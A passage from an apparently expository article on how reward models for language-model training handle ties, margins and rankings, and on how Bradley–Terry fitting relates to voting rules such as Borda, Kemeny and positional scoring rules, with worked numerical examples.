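The margin loss pushes the preferred response's score further above the other's when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss has the same effect as copying the comparison, so one "much better" ballot counts as much as three "slightly better" ballots. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two responses, models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training began from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 with the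 ordinary loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss. These differences are small, and the 2025 HelpSteer3 paper argues that RewardBench is now too easy for the best models and contains clues that can bias its results.

### Labels written by language models

Some developers replace annotators with a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o judged. Wang, Zeng and colleagues warn that the quality of such data depends on the judge's accuracy, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses.

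Model judges also produce ties for reasons unrelated to the responses. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests judges of research ideas, found that language models limited to whole-number ratings often gave exact ties in more than 40–60% of cases. Reward models that gave decimal scores tied far less often. The number of ties also depends on which model is the judge. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked two language models whether the responses in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553.

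Coarse ratings lose information about human preferences in the same way. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators also rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal ratings, 45.5% still had a nonzero overall preference, though NVIDIA's selection of matching votes may have raised that figure. A developer who derives preferences from the ratings would treat all these pairs as ties.

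### Four ways to treat a tie

When developers discard ties, nothing in training pushes the reward model to score equally good responses alike. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, argues that training only on wins and losses can produce reward spikes that a video generator then learns to exploit. It therefore treats all videos that pass a quality check as tied.

Let $d$ be the first response's reward minus the second's. Liu, Pan and colleagues give each comparison a label $z$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is a win for the first response, and use the loss

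$$-z\log\sigma(d)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

A tie has $z=1/2$, so its loss is lowest when the rewards are equal. Intermediate labels such as 0.75 can represent "slightly better".

Some developers of image-editing models instead train on each tie in both directions. *EditReward* (2025) turns a tie into a win for each image because the tie may hide opposite strengths, such as when one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. *$R^2$LR* (2026) uses the same method for the 14,277 ties among its 250,000 training pairs. It then multiplies the average loss by 250,000/264,277, which keeps the overall size of the loss steady despite the extra comparisons. A tie still counts twice as much as it would with a label of one half.

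The fourth treatment predicts ties explicitly. Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1967 with a parameter $\theta\geq 1$, which controls how often ties occur:

$$P(\text{first wins})=\sigma(d-\log\theta),$$

$$P(\text{tie})=(\theta^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\log\theta)\,\sigma(-d-\log\theta).$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of whatever the annotator reported. When $\theta=1$, ties have probability zero and the model is Bradley–Terry. The loss for a win is the same as in Bradley–Terry with a margin of $\log\theta$.

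The slope of the loss measures how strongly a tie pushes the two rewards together. The table gives the slope when the rewards are 1 or 3 apart.

| Treatment of a tie | Slope at a gap of 1 | Slope at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard it | 0 | 0 |
| Label it one half | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Train in both directions | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Rao–Kupper with $\theta=5$ | 0.28 | 0.79 |

When the gap between two responses is small, the Rao–Kupper loss is close to the half-label loss because a reported tie is unsurprising. It is closer to the loss from training in both directions when the gap is large.

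Liu, Ge and Zhu use $\theta=5$ in their main experiments, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same value for video. This value is high because it implies that two responses with equal rewards tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)=2/3$. The median tie rate among closely matched models on Chatbot Arena is 21.1%, which would correspond to a $\theta$ of about 1.5.

### What does a tie measure?

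Liu, Ge and Zhu argue that the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss underestimates how far apart responses are if annotators see ties but the form makes them choose. They assume that annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random when they see a tie. If the true gap is $\Delta$, the fitted gap is then

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}.$$

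Suppose the true gap is 2 and $\theta$ is 5. About 59.6% of annotators prefer the first response, 2.6% prefer the second and 37.7% see a tie. If those who see a tie choose by coin toss, the first response gets 78.5% of the votes, and the fitted gap is only 1.3. The half label gives the same fitted gap because half a win is the average result of a coin toss. Discarding the ties overstates the gap instead. The first response then wins 95.8% of the remaining comparisons, and the fitted gap is 3.1.

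All these methods score the same response higher, so the size of the gap matters only if later training uses it. It is also not obvious that 2 is the right gap. Liu, Pan and colleagues want the reward model to estimate the share of people who would prefer the first response. By that standard, 78.5% and the gap of 1.3 are correct.

They assume only that the average label equals this share, however many options the form has. They call this assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report that 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds when the true weight was 1,198. They prove that, under this assumption, a finer scale leaves the expected loss unchanged but reduces the risk of fitting noise. To make the assumption more plausible, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

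Liu, Pan and colleagues have three objections to tie parameters:

- A developer has to tune $\theta$.
- The chance of a tie is worth predicting in football, but a reward model only has to capture the general direction of people's preferences.
- The Rao–Kupper model covers only wins, losses and ties, and a five-point scale would need two more parameters.

The objection about tuning has some merit, because Liu, Ge and Zhu's results vary with $\theta$. The objection about prediction is weaker, because including ties in the model changes the gaps between rewards even if no one uses the model to predict ties. The half label also assumes that people who report a tie would split evenly if they had to choose. That is plausible when the two answers are equally good, but it is only a guess when an annotator could not compare them.

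### What the experiments found

Liu, Ge and Zhu first used the Rao–Kupper model to simulate judgements from a known reward function. The model trained with ties estimated the gaps more accurately than the Bradley–Terry model, by 0.021 on average for $\theta=2$ and 0.035 for $\theta=10$. Since the simulated annotators followed the Rao–Kupper model exactly, the result confirms the theory but doesn't show that people follow the model.

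The other experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's reward depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to write it than a frozen copy of the starting model is. Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected the loss to account for forced choices in a human-labelled dataset without ties. A small model's accuracy on unseen comparisons rose from 53.3% to 55.8% with $\theta=2$, 60.4% with $\theta=5$ and 59.6% with $\theta=10$. With a larger model and $\theta=5$, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons where they picked a winner.

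They then trained on the ties that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had labelled. The more ties the training data contained, the more often the judges preferred the chatbot trained with the tie loss to one trained with ordinary DPO. Its win rate was well above 50% when all the pairs were ties. But at the start of standard DPO training, the chatbot is identical to its frozen copy, so all the gaps are zero and the tie loss is already at its minimum. Training only on ties should therefore leave the chatbot unchanged. The result suggests that picking arbitrary winners for tied pairs does harm, but it is little evidence on whether the tie loss works better than discarding those pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) develops similar losses from the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models of ties.

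Liu, Pan and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for the population, simulated labels from its scores, and trained two small reward models on those labels. They then measured the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from the training data.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Win, tie or loss | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
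| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a tie option helped both models, but going from three levels to five made little difference. Another experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

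The gains from ties are small and uneven, though accuracy on data like the training set improved more consistently. Both models failed when trained only on ties, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly. The experiment replaced decisive pairs with ties, but a developer who already has ties can add them to the decisive pairs. Liu, Pan and colleagues expect discarding the ties to do worse than the 0% row, since it leaves fewer training pairs.

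*RENEW* (2026) used simulated labels to compare two ways of handling ties, discarding them and labelling them one half, in models that predict what happens in mazes and puzzles. The differences were small and did not consistently favour either method.

Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 tests how reward models score equally good answers. It includes 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

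Reward models can do well on this test without a tie loss, but the starting model can make a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained several models with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the same combined data. One built on Tulu 3 8B scored 60.6, and one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops these 102 tie prompts because they do not fit its evaluation setting.

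### Losses for whole rankings

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats its comparisons as independent, which makes Omar's ballot look less likely than it is. If all four jumper answers were equally good, he would pick B as his favourite with probability 1/4. But his ballot splits into three comparisons that B wins, and three independent coin tosses would all favour B with probability only 1/8.

The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward. The probability of Tessa's ranking, C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B, is

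$$\frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}+e^{r_D}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_D}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_D}}\cdot\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. With only two responses, it is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

Developers can use top-truncated ballots without any new assumption about how annotators choose. They stop multiplying factors where the annotator stopped ranking. Omar's ballot contributes one factor, for choosing B from all four answers, and Ruth's contributes two, for choosing A from four and then B from the remaining three. The product for each ballot equals the sum of the probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with it. The unranked answers still appear in the denominators, so they count as having lost to the ranked ones. If Omar never read D, the developer should remove it from his denominator.

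Other partial ballots are harder to work with. If an annotator names only the best and worst of nine responses, the direct method is to add up the probabilities of all 5,040 possible orders of the seven in between. The model must be extended further to handle ties that annotators report. A model in which annotators repeatedly remove the worst response also generally gives different probabilities from one in which they repeatedly pick the best.

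Liu, Ge and Zhu note that researchers have applied the Plackett–Luce model in RLHF. Liu, Pan and colleagues object that losses based only on rank order add noise when they force an order on nearly tied responses. One alternative gives more weight to pairs with larger differences in quality, but it needs a numerical score for every response, which people find hard to give.

### The decisions in each pipeline

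The losses also differ in how much weight they give a long ranking. If every pair has the same weight, Tessa's full ranking counts twice as much as Omar's single favourite. Averaging over the pairs on each ballot gives the two ballots equal weight. Under Plackett–Luce, Tessa's ballot contributes three choices and Omar's one.

| Pipeline | What a tie counts for | What an unranked response counts for | Long ballots against short ones |
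|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Nothing | Does not arise, as labellers rank every response they see | Equal total weight if neither has ties |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | No tie option, and split votes count for nothing | Nothing | Every ballot is one comparison |
| Scaled loss in HelpSteer2-Preference | As above | Nothing | One comparison each, but "much better" counts three times |
| Half label, as in Liu, Pan and colleagues | Half a win for each response | Nothing | Every pair counts once |
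| Both directions, as in *$R^2$LR* | A full win for each response | Nothing | A tied pair counts as two comparisons |
| Rao–Kupper, as in Liu, Ge and Zhu | Evidence of a small gap, depending on $\theta$ | Nothing | Every pair counts once |
| Plackett–Luce on top-truncated ballots | Needs an extended model | A loss to every ranked response | One choice for each ranked response, except the last in a full ranking |

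## Is a trained reward model a scoring rule?

A trained reward model can be a scoring rule. If annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, and the model can give each response any score, training ranks the responses as the Borda rule would. If some pairs get more comparisons than others, the ranking can violate consistency, which no positional scoring rule does.

Real reward models are less free to score each response independently, because they compute scores from features that many responses share. Ignoring this restriction separates the effect of the loss from the effect of the features.

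### Predicted wins equal observed wins

Let $n_{xy}$ be the number of times annotators compared $x$ with $y$, and let $W(x)$ be the number of comparisons that $x$ won. Training minimises the sum of $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ over all comparisons, where $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser. At the minimum, the slope of the loss is zero for every reward. Each time $x$ beats $y$, the comparison adds $-(1-\sigma(r_x-r_y))$ to the slope for $r_x$, and each time $x$ loses to $y$, it adds $\sigma(r_x-r_y)$. The slope is therefore zero exactly when

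$$W(x)=\sum_{y\neq x} n_{xy}\,\sigma(r_x-r_y).$$

The right-hand side is the number of wins the fitted model predicts for $x$. So each response's predicted total wins equal its observed total, although the two can differ for a particular pair.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red ≻ green ≻ blue, and three rank blue ≻ red ≻ green. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all fifteen comparisons gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green.

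| Comparison | Observed wins for the first colour | Predicted wins for the first colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red against green | 5 of 5 | 4.12 |
| Red against blue | 2 of 5 | 2.88 |
| Blue against green | 3 of 5 | 3.88 |

Red has 7 wins in both columns. But the model predicts that 58% of people will prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Red's unanimous wins over green raise its reward above blue's.

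The slopes also show why the Bradley–Terry model differs from a scoring rule. A win over $y$ pushes $x$'s reward up by $1-\sigma(r_x-r_y)$, the probability the model gave to $x$ losing. An unexpected win therefore raises $x$'s reward more than an expected one, and whether a win is unexpected depends on everyone else's ballots. A scoring rule gives a ballot the same points whatever the other ballots contain.

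If a response has won all its comparisons, raising its reward always reduces the loss, so no finite rewards fit the data best. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) show in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that a best fit exists exactly when, within each group of responses linked by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from every response to every other. If this condition holds and comparisons link all the responses, the best fit is unique up to adding the same constant to every reward.

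Adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r_x^2$ to the loss guarantees a single finite solution. At that solution, the observed wins of each $x$ equal its predicted wins plus $\lambda r_x$. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves the corresponding relation for average win rates.

### When the fitted order is the Borda order

Suppose annotators compare every pair $n$ times. Imagine also comparing each response with itself $n$ times, which would give it $n/2$ wins. The fitting condition, with the penalty included, becomes

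$$W(x)+\frac{n}{2}=\lambda r_x+n\sum_{z}\sigma(r_x-r_z),$$

where the sum now runs over all the responses, including $x$. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $r_x$ for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward, and responses with equal wins must have equal rewards.

If everyone ranks all the responses and the developer gives every pair equal weight, each pair gets one comparison per person. The number of comparisons a response wins is then its Borda score. In the colour example, red's score is 7, blue's is 6 and green's is 2, so the reward model ranks red first even though three of the five people put blue first.

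The best-known version of this result is by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It makes the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many responses.
- The developer has unlimited data and chooses pairs uniformly at random.
- The probability $p(x,y)$ that a random annotator prefers $x$ to $y$ is fixed for each pair, with indifference counted as half a preference each way.
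- The learned reward can be any function of the response.
- Training finds the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, with or without the penalty. Without the penalty, a minimum must exist.

Let $m$ be the number of responses, and define the Borda count of $x$ as

$$BC(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_y p(x,y).$$

Under these assumptions, $r_x>r_y$ if and only if $BC(x)>BC(y)$.

The theorem does not assume that annotators agree or that the Bradley–Terry model describes any of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In their formal model, the hidden context has the same distribution for every pair, so the people who compare A with B are not systematically different from those who compare A with C. In a small simulation that met these conditions, the learned scores closely followed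 the Borda count and diverged from the responses' average utility.

The theorem requires equal counts but not unlimited data, since the derivation above works for any finite dataset with equal counts. Summaries of the theorem often omit the equal-counts condition. Maura-Rivero and colleagues title their discussion "RLHF Implements Borda", and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) states that preference-learning objectives implicitly use specific voting rules, most notably the Borda count. Both statements are true of balanced data.

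Some real datasets are balanced, at least within each prompt. A prompt with only two responses has just one pair, so the Borda rule is a majority vote. InstructGPT's rankings also covered every pair of responses to a prompt before OpenAI dropped the ties.

Discarding ties can change the winner. Suppose ten annotators compare each pair of three responses, with these results:

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
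|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A against C | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| B against C | 7 | 3 | 0 |

If each tie counts as half a win, every pair still has ten comparisons, and B comes first with 12 wins to A's 11 and C's 7. If the developer discards the ties, A has won 75% of its remaining comparisons with C and B has won 70% of its comparisons with C, so A gets the highest reward. Discarding ties therefore changes the Borda order, which the half label preserves.

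Giving every response the same number of comparisons is also not enough. In the next example, each of the four responses appears in twenty comparisons, but annotators never compare A with B or C with D.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against C | 6–4 |
| A against D | 6–4 |
| C against B | 9–1 |
| D against B | 9–1 |

C and D have 13 wins each, A has 12 and B has 2. The fitted rewards are about 0.41 for A, 0 for C and D, and −2.20 for B, and they match the result of every pair exactly. A has the highest reward because it beat C and D, whose extra wins came against the much weaker B.

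No positional scoring rule gives this result. When every ballot is a single comparison, such a rule gives a fixed number of points for each win and a fixed number for each loss. If a win is worth more than a loss, C and D tie for first place. If a loss is worth more, B comes first, and if they are worth the same, all four tie. The fitted model gives A extra credit for the strength of its opponents.

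### How much each ballot counts

How a developer weights ballots of different lengths can change the fitted order. Suppose two people report only A ≻ B and a third ranks B ≻ C ≻ A. The third ballot splits into the comparisons B over C, B over A, and C over A.

With equal weights, A and B each have two wins and two losses, and C has one of each. Every response wins half its comparisons, which is what equal rewards predict, so all three tie.

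A developer who wants each ballot to count equally would instead give each comparison from the third ballot a weight of 1/3. A then beats B by 2 to 1/3. C beats A and loses to B, each with weight 1/3, so the fitting condition puts C's reward midway between those of A and B.

| Weight of each comparison in the ranking | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| 1/3 | 0.59 | −0.59 | 0 | A, C, B |

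The rankings and the form of the loss function are unchanged. The result differs only because the developer has reduced the influence of the longest ballot, a choice that scoring rules also leave open.

Changing the weights also changes the winner in the jumper example. With equal weights on all fourteen comparisons, the fitted rewards are about 0.25 for A, 0.17 for B, 0.09 for C and −0.51 for D. If each person's ballot has the same total weight instead, B comes first, because Omar's three comparisons now count for as much as Tessa's six.

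Restricted majoritarianism and the splitting axiom select these two weightings. But the Bradley–Terry fit combines comparisons differently from Terzopoulou and Endriss's rules, so their theorems do not automatically apply to it.

Changing the weights cannot turn the reward model into an arbitrary scoring rule. Among scoring rules that give more points to higher places, only the Borda rule depends solely on the share of people who prefer each response in each pair, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. Copeland's rule also depends only on these shares, so a developer could implement it by changing how the reward model uses them.

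### When two batches agree and their combination does not

One of the axioms fails when the data are uneven. For example, suppose a developer collects two batches of comparisons, and in both, annotators compare A and B only with C.

| Comparisons | A against C | B against C | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 20–10 (67%) | 3–2 (60%) | A, B, C |
| Second batch | 9–1 (90%) | 80–10 (89%) | A, B, C |
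| Both | 29–11 (73%) | 83–12 (87%) | B, A, C |

When a response has only one opponent, the fitting condition makes the predicted win rate for that pair equal the observed one. The gap between the two rewards is then the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. If C's reward is 0, the first batch gives A a reward of $\log(20/10)\approx 0.69$ and B a reward of $\log(3/2)\approx 0.41$. The second batch gives A 2.20 and B 2.08, so A comes first in both batches. In the combined data, A's reward is $\log(29/11)\approx 0.97$ and B's is $\log(83/12)\approx 1.93$, so B comes first.

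A is the only winner in both batches, so consistency requires A to win alone in the combined data. Bradley–Terry fitting on sparse comparisons violates this requirement, so it is not a positional scoring rule. It isn't a composite scoring rule either, because composite rules break ties with further lists of points and still satisfy consistency.

The fit satisfies the other axioms when the data determine finite rewards. It ignores who made each comparison, and renaming the responses renames the rewards in the same way. Under that condition, enough copies of a dataset also outweigh any fixed addition to it, because small changes in the proportions of comparisons move the rewards only slightly.

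This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. C did much better in the first batch than in the second. Three-quarters of A's comparisons came from the first batch, but only 5 of B's 95 did. A looks worse in the combined data partly because it faced C more often where C was doing well. The same thing happened earlier with the rule that chose the response with the highest share of wins.

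The two batches might come from different groups of annotators, one of which likes C more than the other. The batch is then a hidden context whose distribution varies between pairs, which violates the assumption that it is the same for every pair. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not help, because multiplying every number in the table by a thousand leaves the fitted rewards unchanged.

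A balanced design would have kept A ahead. If annotators had compared A and B each with C 30 times in the first batch and 90 times in the second, with the same win rates, A would have won 101 of its 120 comparisons and B 98.

Giving each pair equal weight after the data are collected doesn't solve the problem. Procaccia and colleagues use a loss that depends on each pair's proportion of wins, not its number of comparisons. This restores the Borda order for the observed proportions if every pair was compared at least once. But in the two-batch example, annotators never compared A with B, and the fit already matches the other two proportions exactly, so reweighting those pairs changes nothing. The reversal is already present in the combined proportions.

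Counting wins minus losses always satisfies consistency, but it already puts B ahead in the second batch, by 70 to 8, largely because B had nine times as many comparisons. So the example doesn't show that consistency is the right requirement for such data.

László Csató has shown that the conflict is not specific to the Bradley–Terry model. *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments* (Csató, 2017) considers two requirements for ranking players:

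- Self-consistency requires players with equivalent results to share a rank, and a player with obviously better results than another to rank strictly higher.
- Order preservation requires two players to keep their order when tournaments are combined, if they had the same order in each and the same players had played the same number of matches.

*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) shows that no ranking method can satisfy both self-consistency and the requirement that matches between other players should not affect how two players rank on all possible tournaments. The conflict does not arise in round-robin tournaments, where everyone plays everyone else. This fits the Borda result, since a reward model trained on balanced comparisons depends only on how many comparisons each response has won.

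### Which axioms the fit satisfies

Noothigattu and colleagues tested whether a large class of models for pairwise comparisons satisfies four axioms. The class includes the Bradley–Terry model and the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal cumulative distribution function in place of the logistic function. As in the examples above, each alternative's score can take any value.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does Bradley–Terry fitting satisfy it? |
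|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and has more wins and fewer losses than B against every other response, A must not score lower than B | Yes |
| Monotonicity | An extra win for A over B must not lower A, or raise B, relative to any response | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority results form a ranking, the scores must follow it | No |
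| Separability | If A scores higher than B in two datasets, it must do so when they are combined | No |

Separability is the ranking version of consistency. Noothigattu and colleagues regard monotonicity as their main result because it guarantees that an annotator's vote for A over B cannot hurt A. *Paired comparisons analysis* had already established monotonicity for the Bradley–Terry model. However, an extra win for A over B can still change the order of two other responses.

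Their majority example has three responses. A beats both B and C 3–2, and B beats C 10–1. The majority ranking is A, B, C, but the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.316 for B and −1.256 for C, which puts B first. If B had beaten C only 4–1, A and B would have had equal rewards. Each further win over C raises B's reward relative to A's, even though A still beats B 3–2.

The separability failures for Bradley–Terry depend on comparing some pairs more often than others, but the majority failures do not. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) write in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that both do. In the colour example, the fitted ranking violates the majority ranking even though every pair is compared five times. In simulations with three responses and a random majority ranking, Noothigattu and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry fitting failed to follow the majority ranking 16.6% of the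 time.

This number follows from the Borda equivalence. Suppose every pair gets equal weight, and the shares of people who prefer A to B, A to C and B to C exceed one half by $u$, $v$ and $t$. Then B has a higher win total than A when $t>2u+v$, and C has a higher win total than B when $u>v+2t$. If the three margins are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range, each reversal has probability 1/12, and they cannot happen together, so the failure rate is 1/6.

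Their separability example works differently from the two batches above. In one dataset, A beats C by 6–4 and C beats B by 100–1. In the other, A again beats C by 6–4, and B beats A by 100–1. The model ranks A above C when fitted to either dataset alone. When fitted to both, it ranks C above A and predicts that C would win about 98% of their comparisons, because the combined data strongly favour C over B and B over A. Noothigattu and colleagues call this behaviour "perfectly sensible", which seems right, since the combined 12–8 result for A over C is weak evidence compared with two results of 100–1.

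They also measured how often separability fails when annotators compare all pairs equally often. With three alternatives, the Thurstone–Mosteller model failed on about 1.5% of random pairs of datasets. The Bradley–Terry model would never fail here. Its logistic function reduces the fitting condition to a count of wins, so its order depends only on wins, which add up when the datasets are combined.

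Like every positional scoring rule, Bradley–Terry fitting fails pairwise majority consistency. On uneven data it also fails Young's consistency axiom. This counts against it only if a good method must have at least one of these two properties. *Paired comparisons analysis* uses a different list of properties and finds that Bradley–Terry fitting is among the best of the methods it examines.

Developers can move the fit closer to majority rule by reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, report that Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to do this that satisfies both Pareto and majority conditions, even with shared features. Ge and colleagues prove that the ordinary loss can violate both conditions in that setting. The reweighted method can't be a positional scoring rule either, for the reason just given.

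### Near-duplicate responses

Even with balanced comparisons, the fitted order depends on which responses the developer includes. Suppose 60% of people prefer B to A, 85% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C. A's win rates against the other two add up to 1.25 and B's to 1.20, so A gets the highest reward. If the developer adds an exact copy of B, which provides no new information about anyone's preferences, A's total rises by 0.40 and B's by 0.50, putting B ahead of A by 1.70 to 1.65.

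Voting theorists call a rule that resists such changes independent of clones. Procaccia and colleagues extend the idea to nearly identical responses, such as two answers that differ by one synonym. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty is not robust to adding such responses, but that their alternative, which gives less weight to responses that resemble others in the dataset, is robust. In the example above, giving B and its copy half the weight each would put A ahead again.

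They also tested both methods on answers to a single prompt, with language models writing the answers and acting as annotators. Adding near-duplicate answers changed the standard method's rewards much more than the weighted method's. The weighted method requires a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the distance between their vector representations, so the developer has to decide which differences matter.

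Duplicates can also gain from chance alone. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards that rank chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. They assume that every pair gets the same number of votes and that the model describes voters correctly, so unlimited votes would reveal the true order. With limited votes, a company that submits two copies of a chatbot gets two chances at a lucky score. The paper proposes asking each company to rank its own chatbots. If that ranking conflicts with the fitted scores, every chatbot involved in the conflict gets the lowest score among them, so a lucky copy no longer helps.

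## Does it matter that a reward model outputs numbers rather than a winner?

It matters because consistency requires a rule to preserve whatever two groups agree on, and what counts as agreement depends on what the rule returns. Young's theorem is about rules that return winners. Similar conditions lead to other rules when the output is a ranking, or a lottery that gives each alternative a probability of being chosen. A reward model returns a number for each response. Two batches of data rarely produce the same number for every response, so requiring consistency of the numbers constrains the rule very little.

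Lederer's *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (2024) gives an example that distinguishes these outputs. Three people rank A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, two rank B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A, and two rank C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Borda rule | C 13 points, B 12, A 11, D 6 |
| Bradley–Terry fit | C 0.38, B 0.23, A 0.08, D −0.69 |
| Kemeny's rule, which minimises disagreement with the ballots | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| Maximal lottery, which no alternative beats on average | A 3/7, C 3/7, B 1/7 |

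### Agreement on a ranking

Smith's 1973 theorem covers rules that return a single ranking, possibly with ties. As Lederer states it, such a rule is a positional scoring rule if and only if it is anonymous, neutral, continuous and separable. Separability is the theorem's version of consistency, and it applies to each pair of alternatives.

Young and Levenglick instead study rules that return a set of strict rankings, with more than one ranking only in case of a tie. They call a rule consistent if, whenever its results for two groups have rankings in common, its result for the merged group is exactly those common rankings. Two committees that both put A first but disagree about the order of B and C have no ranking in common, so this condition doesn't require the merged committee to put A first.

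This leaves room for Kemeny's rule. With $M(a,b)$ again the majority margin of $a$ over $b$, it returns the rankings with the highest value of

$$\sum_{a\text{ above }b} M(a,b).$$

These rankings also have the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. In Lederer's example, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D scores 14, while the Borda order, C ≻ B ≻ A ≻ D, scores 4.

Young and Levenglick prove that, among rules that return sets of rankings, Kemeny's rule is the only one that is neutral, consistent and Condorcet. "Condorcet" here means that if more voters prefer $a$ to $b$ than the reverse, no returned ranking puts $b$ immediately above $a$. If the two are tied and adjacent in a returned ranking, swapping them must give another returned ranking. Lederer points out that authors often misstate the theorem by requiring only that a Condorcet winner come first, which is a weaker condition.

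John Kemeny had left open whether to minimise the total distance from the ballots or the total squared distance. Young and Levenglick favour the total distance because the squared version can contradict the majority.

They had also proved that no rule for choosing winners can be both consistent and Condorcet. The nine ballots that made Copeland's rule inconsistent show how Kemeny's rule avoids this result. For the first six ballots, which form a balanced cycle, Kemeny's rule returns three tied rankings, A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B. For the other three it returns A ≻ C ≻ B, and for all nine it returns C ≻ A ≻ B. A is a winner in both groups, but C wins when they merge, so Kemeny's rule is inconsistent as a way of choosing winners. The ranking version of consistency doesn't apply here, because the two groups have no ranking in common.

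Once trained, a reward model can rank any subset of the responses, and removing a response leaves the order of the others unchanged. Lederer calls this property agenda consistency. Kemeny's rule lacks it. In the seven-ballot example, Kemeny's rule puts C above A when they are the only options, but A above C when B is also available.

Lederer proves that a rule that returns rankings for every subset is a positional scoring rule if and only if it is anonymous, neutral, continuous, faithful, agenda consistent and consistent on every subset. Faithfulness here means that the rule respects a single voter's preference between two alternatives. So a developer who wants both one fixed number per response and consistency for every pair still ends up with a scoring rule.

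Bradley–Terry fitting on uneven data fails even the ranking version of consistency, since the two batches in the previous section each gave the order A, B, C but together gave B, A, C. It also violates a weaker condition from Maskin, that if several groups produce the same strict ranking, the top alternative must stay on top when the groups are combined. Maskin knows of no rule in practical use that violates this condition. But the rules he considers take full rankings, and on full rankings Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda, which satisfies the condition.

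### Agreement on the best fit

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of voting. In the first, votes express tastes, and the aim is to find a compromise. In the second, some alternatives really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which. A natural method under the second view is maximum likelihood, which picks the outcome that would have made the observed ballots most probable. Bradley–Terry fitting also uses maximum likelihood, but the outcome it picks is a reward function.

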